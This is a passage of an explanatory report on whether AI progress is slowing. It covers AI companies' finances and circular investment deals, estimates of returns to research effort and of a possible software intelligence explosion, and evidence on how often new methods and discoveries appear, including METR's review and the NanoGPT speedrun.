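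Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The near-term bills look manageable. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its share sale in November brought in about $79 billion more. To pay the rest, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing or investors to keep lending.

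Outsiders know less about OpenAI's finances than about Anthropic's. Anthropic disclosed its finances to sell shares, but OpenAI is not expected to go public before 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money invested in AI developers returns to the investors as revenue. A chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in a developer, which then commits to buying chips or computing power from that investor. In April 2026, for example, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon records Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue, which helps to justify building more data centres.

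Amazon's new investment covers at most a quarter of the promised purchases, and Anthropic has to find the rest of the money elsewhere, so the deal doesn't make that revenue fake. But if suppliers also provide much of the rest, sales can grow for years without matching growth in what outside customers pay. The Week cites an estimate by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, that more than half of all the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies.

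Circular deals also spread losses. If an AI developer can't pay, its supplier loses both a customer and part of its investment. The BIS warned in its 2026 annual report that companies often disclose little about these deals and may pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026). *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, argues that companies invest more than the technology is worth to society when they compete for a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue. Debt and circular stakes then make a bust worse by forcing companies to sell specialised equipment cheaply.

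It is hard to tell from the accounts how much demand comes from end customers. The Week reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft provide almost half of Anthropic's revenue. Some of that money comes from outside customers, because Microsoft uses Anthropic's models in its own products and cloud companies resell them. But Anthropic has disclosed that a significant portion of its customers are AI startups that themselves depend on investors.

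### Does revenue growth support the spending?

The optimistic case is that customers want more computing power than companies can supply. Growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose from 43% to 48% in one quarter, and Microsoft spent less than it had planned only because suppliers delivered some capacity late. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power because demand exceeded what it had booked. Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and a charge linked to employees' charitable donations. Companies also spend money on a data centre years before they recoup it, so negative cash flow is normal during construction.

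Signed contracts also support this view. Microsoft's customers have committed to $677 billion of future purchases, 73% more than a year earlier. But these contracts are weaker evidence than they appear. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable* reports that, according to the BIS, circular deals account for a sizeable share of the sector's future revenue.

Pessimists doubt that AI revenue can grow enough to justify the spending. The Week cites estimates that AI companies need $3.5 trillion a year by 2032, and considers this unlikely. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier. That is about $440 billion a year. Even if all of it counted as AI revenue, it would have to grow by 41% a year to reach $3.5 trillion by 2032. Much of it has nothing to do with AI, so the AI part would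 have to grow faster.

There are early signs of slower growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter after rising by 144% in the second, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. Blodget (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that revenue barely grew between July and September. But the quarterly totals also fit growth of about 34% a month in spring and 6% a month in summer, and 6% a month still doubles revenue in a year. A shortage of computing power could also explain part of the slowdown.

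Investors have become more cautious. On 25 November, Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that, days after their debut, Anthropic's shares were trading well below their $83 offer price. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had reached almost 18%, a sign that lenders saw a serious risk of default.

Today's funding is inflated in the sense defined above, because current revenue does not cover the spending or the commitments. To avoid also being a mistake, it needs several more years of very fast revenue growth. Revenue has grown fast enough so far to make that possible, which was never true of expert systems, but a few years of merely good growth would leave many companies unable to pay for their commitments.

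### How a crash would reach research

A funding crash would probably hit construction first. Companies like CoreWeave could no longer afford to borrow, and they would cancel data centres they had not yet started. Existing chips would still run and nearly finished buildings would still open, so computing power would keep growing for a while.

AI developers would then have to save money, and research would be easier to cut than long-term contracts such as leases. A company could move chips from experiments to paying customers, probably starting with the large experiments that test whether an idea still works at scale. Researchers would have as many ideas but could test fewer of them. Slower growth in computing power would also make AI's abilities take longer to double.

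Job cuts would follow, some researchers would leave the field, and fewer students would enter it. Researchers who stayed would have reason to choose cheaper topics with quick commercial uses, such as making existing models less expensive to run. This shift could do lasting damage if it ended work that needed years of support. It could also help by pushing people away from an overcrowded approach, as the last AI winter did when researchers turned to statistical learning.

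AI funding could crash even if researchers still had plenty of new ideas. Higher interest rates, new limits on data centres or a price war could each cause a crash. A price war could even result from good research, if new methods made capable models so cheap that nobody could earn back the cost of the old ones.

The history of neural networks shows that funding can be a poor measure of what is left to discover. Researchers largely abandoned an early version, the perceptron, in the 1970s after Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that it could not solve some simple problems. Networks with more layers can solve those problems, and today's language models are networks of that kind.

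Progress would slow after a crash under all three readings, because research effort would fall. If effort halves and output per unit of effort stays the same, as in the early-stage reading, the pace of progress falls by 50%. With the same halving of effort, the pace falls by 65% if output per unit also falls by 30%, as in the earlier example of the funding-driven reading, and by 80% if output per unit falls by 60%, as in the example for slowing breakthroughs. Companies in financial trouble might also publish less about their research effort, which would make these cases harder to distinguish.

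## Whether each advance in AI takes more research effort than the last

Each doubling in the efficiency of AI methods probably takes more research effort than the last. This isn't a sign that AI is near the top of its S-curve, because computer chips followed the same pattern through four decades of rapid progress. How quickly the required effort rises matters more, but the estimates for AI are too rough to show whether it is rising faster than it used to.

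### How economists measure research productivity

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the yearly percentage growth of a technology by the "effective number of researchers" working on it. That number is research spending divided by a scientist's wage, or how many scientists the budget could hire if it paid for nothing else. As the OECD points out, it is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment.

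Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. According to the magazine Asterisk, the industry kept up this growth of 35% a year for 50 years. But Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining that rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by the same factor. They found the same pattern in every industry they examined.

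This standard is demanding because productivity counts as constant only if the same number of researchers can achieve the same percentage increase every year. A 35% increase adds far more transistors to a modern chip than to a chip from 1971.

Fort and coauthors reached a different result using four decades of data on American firms' research spending, patents and growth. According to the think tank EIG, they found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before. Both findings could be right, because a firm can get more ideas per dollar while each idea improves its products by a smaller percentage.

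### The research equation

Economists usually describe this process with one equation, which Whitfill and colleagues adapted by putting computing power for experiments in place of research effort:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, $A$. For AI, $A$ is usually algorithmic efficiency. $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant.

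The exponent $\lambda$ captures the stepping-on-toes effect, or duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. The exponent $\beta$ captures the fishing-out effect, or the loss of easy ideas. If $\beta$ is 1, the growth rate halves each time the technology doubles, unless effort rises.

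When research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as effort. This ratio, called the *returns to research*, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Each doubling of technology takes 1.4 times as much effort as the last if returns are 2, twice as much if they are 1, and four times as much if they are 0.5. Research productivity falls in all three cases.

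Moore's law had high returns by this measure. Chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so returns were about 5. Each doubling took about 15% more effort than the last, which compounds to a factor of 18 over 20 doublings.

Returns of 1 become an important threshold if AI systems take over the research. Ord explains the usual argument. The amount of AI labour equals the computing power available for research, $C$, multiplied by efficiency, because more efficient methods let the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing $R$ with $CA$ gives

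$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, returns are above 1 and growth speeds up as efficiency rises, even with no new chips, but growth slows if returns are below 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The example starts with one AI researcher, and the number doubles whenever efficiency doubles. The table extends their example to a fourth doubling.

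| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, returns of 0.63 | Months taken | Papers needed, returns of 1.7 | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With returns of 1.7, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though physical limits would prevent this in reality. If a single human wrote all the papers at a constant speed, each doubling would take longer than the last in both cases.

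Returns below 1 can still allow a burst of progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if AI takes over all the research when efficiency is doubling every month, returns of 0.7 produce a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Forethought reports a median estimate of returns of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

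Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4. They went above the image recognition estimate because other improvements multiply the gains from better training, and because efficiency figures leave out new abilities. They thought each could double the estimate. Both adjustments are judgments, so little data supports the top of their range.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the returns to research effort at about 1 for language models. They assume that efficiency triples every year and that effort does too, because staff numbers and computing power for experiments have both roughly tripled each year. METR researchers led the work and first released it in July 2026.

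In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gets almost the same answer from different data. The paper measures how cheaply a trained model can do a given task, since this determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Its main source is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Combining this with three estimates of training efficiency gives efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so returns are 1.07.

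Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | – |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
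| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several | – | 1–4 |

The estimates agree more closely than their quality justifies. Several use Epoch AI's data, and small changes in the assumptions move the result across the threshold. If effort triples each year, efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year (one estimate for small models) gives returns of 0.4, while Ho's more recent best guess of tenfold a year gives 2.1.

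Estimates of returns to research effort depend just as much on how effort is measured. If efficiency triples each year, dividing its growth by the growth of staff alone gives returns of about 1.3. Returns fall to just under 1 if effort also includes computing power, which grows fourfold a year, with the same weight as staff. Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting each input by its share of research spending, but AI companies don't publish those shares.

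These estimates also leave out research work done by AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work counts as research effort, effort has recently grown faster than in these estimates, and returns may be lower.

### What happens if the supply of chips stops growing

Past researchers had more computing power every year, so historical returns to research effort may overstate what returns would be if the number of chips were fixed. Forethought lowers its range to 0.5–2 for that case. Without more chips, AI companies could run fewer experiments than they would like. They would also lose a source of easy ideas, because each increase in the size of training runs lets researchers try methods that were useless at smaller sizes.

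Better methods would offset some of this by making each experiment cheaper. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train it.

How much chips limit research depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. If there is no substitution, a million extra AI researchers would add nothing once all the chips for experiments were in use.

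### Larger teams and longer reference lists

Some researchers study how scientists work for signs that research is getting harder. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, which economists call the *burden of knowledge*. Scientists may respond by specialising, which would lead to bigger teams and longer reference lists.

Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for signs that each advance takes more research effort than the last in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. The sample contained 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing journals and conferences, and 1,422 arXiv preprints with more than 15 citations each. The average number of authors and references per paper rose in both groups, and faster in the arXiv preprints. Earlier studies had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

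In a reply, Aaron Scher argued that changes in publishing customs could explain the trend. Graduate students now have to produce more papers, which they can do by joining more projects, and expectations about how many references a paper needs have changed. Scher also suspected that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find by a similar measure.

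Harrison accepted that the original wording was too strong and that academic customs might have contributed, but still saw the results as weak evidence for a rising burden. Teams of inventors on patents have also grown, which academic customs can't explain.

Scher's objection is convincing. Author and reference counts do not measure how much progress a paper makes, so they cannot show how much effort each advance takes. Large AI projects also need big teams to run the computers, even if the ideas are simple. A burden of knowledge would limit people more than AI systems, which can read far more than any person.

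### Can AI sustain its own progress?

Estimates of returns to research effort assume that AI does either all of the research or none of it. Today AI does part of it, so it also matters how much improvements in AI speed up research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Each doubling of efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort, so a 4.5-point increase has to double the amount of research done, or raise it by about 15% per point.

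The actual gain is estimated at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency raises research effort about 1.5-fold instead of twofold.

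Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the real gain even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect has been growing. If the rise from twofold to fourfold came in the last four points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

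The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of the argument is that AI still needs a lot of help with research. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks of under 15 minutes without human intervention. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

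The fourfold figure from Anthropic's engineers implies a smaller gap, with the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. In the same model, a gap of 5 to 10 times would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Research as a whole speeds up less than its staff do because it also depends on experiments. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust people's reports of their own productivity.

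Noah Smith summarises other replies to Naam in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but its evidence includes private data that outsiders can't check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because computers can check the answers. The comparison works well for tasks such as speeding up a small training run, but less well for methods whose value shows only in large, expensive experiments.

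Garicano and Imas support Naam's view. They find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats AI researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, progress requires AI to become efficient enough to supply more and more labour, and to learn new kinds of research task quickly enough that the remaining human work does not delay the rest.

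Efficiency barely passes, with returns of 1.07. The second test looks easier, with returns of 3.45 and a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.2. Tadepalli estimates these returns by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. By this method, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans.

Both tests pass in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges reflect disagreement among sources. The second test may also be harder to pass than it looks, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research.

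Even if Naam is right, AI progress need not slow down soon. The threshold determines whether progress can continue without more people or chips, and companies are still adding both.

### Limits to doing research in parallel

Patel expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a human. But more work speeds up progress only if researchers can divide it up. The standard equation allows for some duplication, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast.

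Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

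AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one much faster. AI researchers also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

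Better tools can raise these limits. AI researchers can share code and experiment records instantly, and Anthropic has developed ways for teams of AI agents to work together. Trammell therefore describes three possible outcomes if returns are above 1. If the tools for working in parallel improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as the standard equation predicts. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less sharply. If they improve more slowly still, automation makes progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

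We can't tell from past data which outcome is likely. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the main limit, so we have had little chance to see what happens when researchers are abundant. Ord identifies a related limit, the time it takes to build one generation of AI and use it to develop the next. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, AI's abilities cannot grow without limit in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

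### Why all three readings can accept falling productivity

A single estimate of returns can fit both the early-stage and funding-driven readings, depending on whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose returns are 2, so that efficiency grows with the square of cumulative effort. As effort rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, efficiency rises from 1 to 4, 9 and 16. Each extra unit of effort adds more efficiency than the last (3, then 5, then 7), which fits the early-stage reading. But the percentage gains shrink from 300% to 125% and then 78%, which fits the funding-driven reading.

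Counting in percentages or doublings is closer to how researchers report AI progress. The equation then supports the funding-driven reading whenever $\beta$ is above zero, because steady growth requires ever more effort. The two columns below show how much it matters when effort stops growing, with different amounts of duplication. In both, returns are 1 and effort triples every year until it levels off.

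| Yearly growth in efficiency | No duplication ($\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 1$) | Much duplication ($\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| While effort triples each year | 3 times | 3 times |
| One year after effort levels off | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Three years after effort levels off | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

Progress slows less in the second column because ideas run out more slowly.

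Breakthroughs are slowing only if returns to research effort are falling fast enough to outweigh the growth in effort. Low productivity alone is not sufficient evidence. If effort triples each year and returns drop from 1 to 0.5, efficiency growth falls from threefold to 1.7-fold a year. A single average for the past decade cannot show whether this is happening.

Yearly estimates of the returns to research effort could distinguish between the three readings, provided they counted chips and AI labour as well as staff. If progress is counted in doublings, steady returns would support the funding-driven reading, and sharply falling returns would support the slowing-breakthroughs reading. The early-stage reading would require returns to rise so fast that each doubling took no more effort than the last. One source for these estimates is records of the hours spent on each improvement in the NanoGPT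 contest, where people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Estimates of how many ideas remain could help show whether returns are likely to fall.

Experiments could separate the effect of researchers duplicating each other's work from the effect of easier ideas running out. Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period and measuring how much faster the larger groups make progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more staff or computing power, or ask managers how much faster they could work with twice as much of either.

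AI companies could also publish how fast their methods are becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The efficiency data would help most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain itself, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

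## How often new methods and discoveries appear

Major new methods are not clearly becoming rarer. Progress in one method, pretraining, had stalled by late 2024, and news reports said that AI progress as a whole was stalling, but reasoning models soon brought further gains. AI has since sped up the discovery of software flaws and mathematical results. Public work on making AI training more efficient shows no similar speed-up so far.

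### The slowdown reports of 2024

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an early champion of training ever larger models. In November 2024, he said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off and that AI was "back in the age of wonder and discovery", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit* (2024). Reuters also reported delays and disappointing results at several companies trying to beat GPT-4.

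A Bloomberg story, which NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, cited unnamed insiders who said OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. The story also reported that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than expected given its size and cost. In a Taipei Times column, Parmy Olson interpreted these reports as signs that AI was in the slowing part of an S-curve, after which the technology would change course.

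The reports were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI's own figures also show that pretraining gains flattened until GPT-5.3. But AI progress as a whole sped up because reasoning models had already arrived. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the reports, and Reuters quoted the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, as seeing "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in the new approach.

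In 2024, Sutskever placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. A year later, he dated it from 2020 to 2025, after an age of research that began in 2012 and before another that would begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He then clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. His claim is about how far current methods can ultimately go, so fast progress in 2026 neither confirms nor refutes it.

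### What counts as a breakthrough

Whether the gaps between major AI methods are growing depends on which methods are listed. A short list might contain AlexNet (the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012), the transformer (2017) and reasoning models (2024). The gaps are five and seven years, which looks like a slowdown.

A longer list could add four more:

- attention, which lets a model weigh the relevant parts of its input (2014)
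- residual connections, which made very deep networks trainable (2015)
- GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples (2020)
- InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings of its answers (2022)

Now the gaps are two, one, two, three, two and two years, with no clear trend. Both lists are defensible.

Even the longer list is too short to show whether major methods are arriving less often. It has four entries for 2012–2017 and three for 2019–2024. If major methods arrived at random and the true rate had halved from four every six years to two, the second period would still have three or more about a third of the time.

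Lists of major discoveries also undercount recent years, because new methods take time to be widely adopted. The LSTM dates from 1997 but became a standard tool for speech recognition and translation only in the 2010s, so a list from 2005 might well have left it out. When METR sorted a set of AI improvements by how deep the ideas were, it reserved "breakthrough" for new research that others had widely adopted, so nothing could qualify in the month it appeared. METR's example is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training). Muon began in a public programming contest in 2024 and counts as a breakthrough because the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it.

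### Disruption scores

Citation data offer a way to avoid picking breakthroughs by hand. The *CD index* measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on:

$$CD = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}$$

Here $n_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_B$ is the number that cite both, and $n_R$ is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means later researchers cite the paper without its references, and a score of −1 means they always cite them together.

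*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) calculated this score for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from each work's first five years. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. For patents in computing and communications, it fell by about 79% between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed roughly constant. If AI research followed this pattern, breakthroughs would be rarer per researcher but not per year, which would fit the funding-driven reading better than the slowing-breakthroughs reading.

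Critics doubt that the decline is real. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to papers with no recorded references, which are more common among older papers and automatically score 1 because $n_B$ and $n_R$ are both zero. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) attributes it to longer reference lists. A paper scores 0.3 if eight later papers cite it but none of its references, two cite both, and ten cite only its references. If longer reference lists lead three of the eight to cite one of its references as well, the score falls to zero, though the paper is as original as before.

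The second problem affects AI directly, since reference lists in AI papers have been growing, as Harrison found. Because of the five-year window, the first papers on reasoning models will also not have a full score until 2029. We therefore cannot use disruption scores to judge where AI research stands now.

### AI abstracts are growing more alike

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked for change in the text of papers instead of their citations. Brand converted the titles and abstracts of about 380,000 preprints from 2015 to 2025 into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Each abstract's score was the distance between its embedding and the average embedding of the 25 most similar abstracts from the previous month.

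Abstracts grew more alike throughout the decade. The only abrupt change was in language processing, where similarity rose quickly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Brand thinks this happened because researchers switched to studying large language models, not necessarily because they used them to do research. More than 40% of the computer science papers in Brand's full-text sample mention language models or a related term.

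A field may crowd into one topic because it has found something productive or because it has few alternatives, and similar abstracts don't show which. The measure may also be biased, because submissions in the AI category have more than quadrupled in recent years. If Brand's monthly samples grew too, the 25 nearest abstracts would be closer even if the range of ideas had stayed the same.

### METR's review of public discoveries

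In August 2026, METR gathered all the public records of discoveries it could find and looked for changes in their pace. Most of these discoveries are in fields other than AI, so they are better evidence of whether AI speeds up research in general than of how often new AI methods appear. METR marked January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might become visible, a date it chose for convenience and did not estimate from the data. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

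The clearest acceleration is in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The table extends METR's partial counts for 2026 to a full year.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
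| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Many of the extra flaws may matter little. The security firm VulnCheck found that new vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers exploited rose by only 10%. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, so that gap may close. METR suggests that people may simply have spent far more on looking for flaws, which can raise the number found without making each one cheaper to find. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free AI use for finding and fixing them.

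In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. New preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more preprints don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Progress on lists of famous open problems is a better guide. AI helped to solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved in three or more dimensions. More problems were also solved in 2026 from a much longer list, the Erdős problems. But solutions to these had already risen in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that.

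METR called the evidence from problem lists weak. It found that two of the best-known lists, David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems from 2000, were too sparse to show a change of pace.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven records of optimization (making a program faster or better by some fixed measure). The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from software improvements since 2013. Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four releases from 2022 to 2025.

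One of the seven, matrix multiplication, looks like the top of an S-curve. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes a number of steps that grows roughly as $n^{\omega}$. Mathematicians lowered the best proven value of $\omega$ from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but the six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. The only proven lower limit on $\omega$ is 2, so even a curve this flat doesn't show that nothing is left to find.

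### Why optimization matters most

Optimization is the closest of METR's three categories to AI research. AI researchers look for more efficient training methods in much the same way, by changing the method, running an experiment and keeping the change if the metric improves. If AI were already making AI research much faster, public optimization records should be among the first places the speedup appears. The comparison is imperfect because much AI research has no agreed metric to improve.

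Secrecy is a bigger problem, because AI companies have good reason to keep efficiency gains to themselves and outsiders hear only about those they announce. Google DeepMind disclosed in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make its models generate text over 15% more efficiently. Anthropic also limits how much its Fable 5 model helps outside users develop frontier language models, so public contests may understate what it can do inside the company. METR considers it quite plausible that discovery is accelerating there without outsiders seeing it.

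### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of AI research in progress is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They try to reach an error of 3.28 in predicting unseen text as quickly as possible. Everyone publishes their code, and each new record builds on the last. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

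METR sorted the first 77 records by the depth and origin of their ideas. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library, made training 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. On a logarithmic scale, that is 89% of the progress. But deeper ideas appeared throughout. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an idea invented in the contest, Muon, compared with a third of the later records.

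In a separate analysis, METR estimated how much work the records took. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates were too low for the contestants' six records, and after a correction they came to about 16 hours per 1%.

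Contestants spent most of this time on ideas that failed. One spent 25 hours on a 0.7% gain, including about 20 hours looking for something that worked. Another tried about 30 ideas over three days before one produced a 3.1% gain.

Neither the average gain per record nor the hours of work per record has shown a clear trend since January 2025. Training became roughly twice as fast in that time, but each further 1% gain still took about as much work as before. In research-productivity terms, ideas were not getting harder to find, which fits the view that AI research is early on the S-curve.

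The full history is less encouraging, because a 1% gain cost only about $200 of labour before January 2025, compared with $2,500 afterwards. In the earlier period, contestants were mostly copying methods that other researchers had already developed. METR estimates that an original idea takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as a copied one. So the cost rose steeply once, when contestants ran low on existing methods to copy, and then levelled off.

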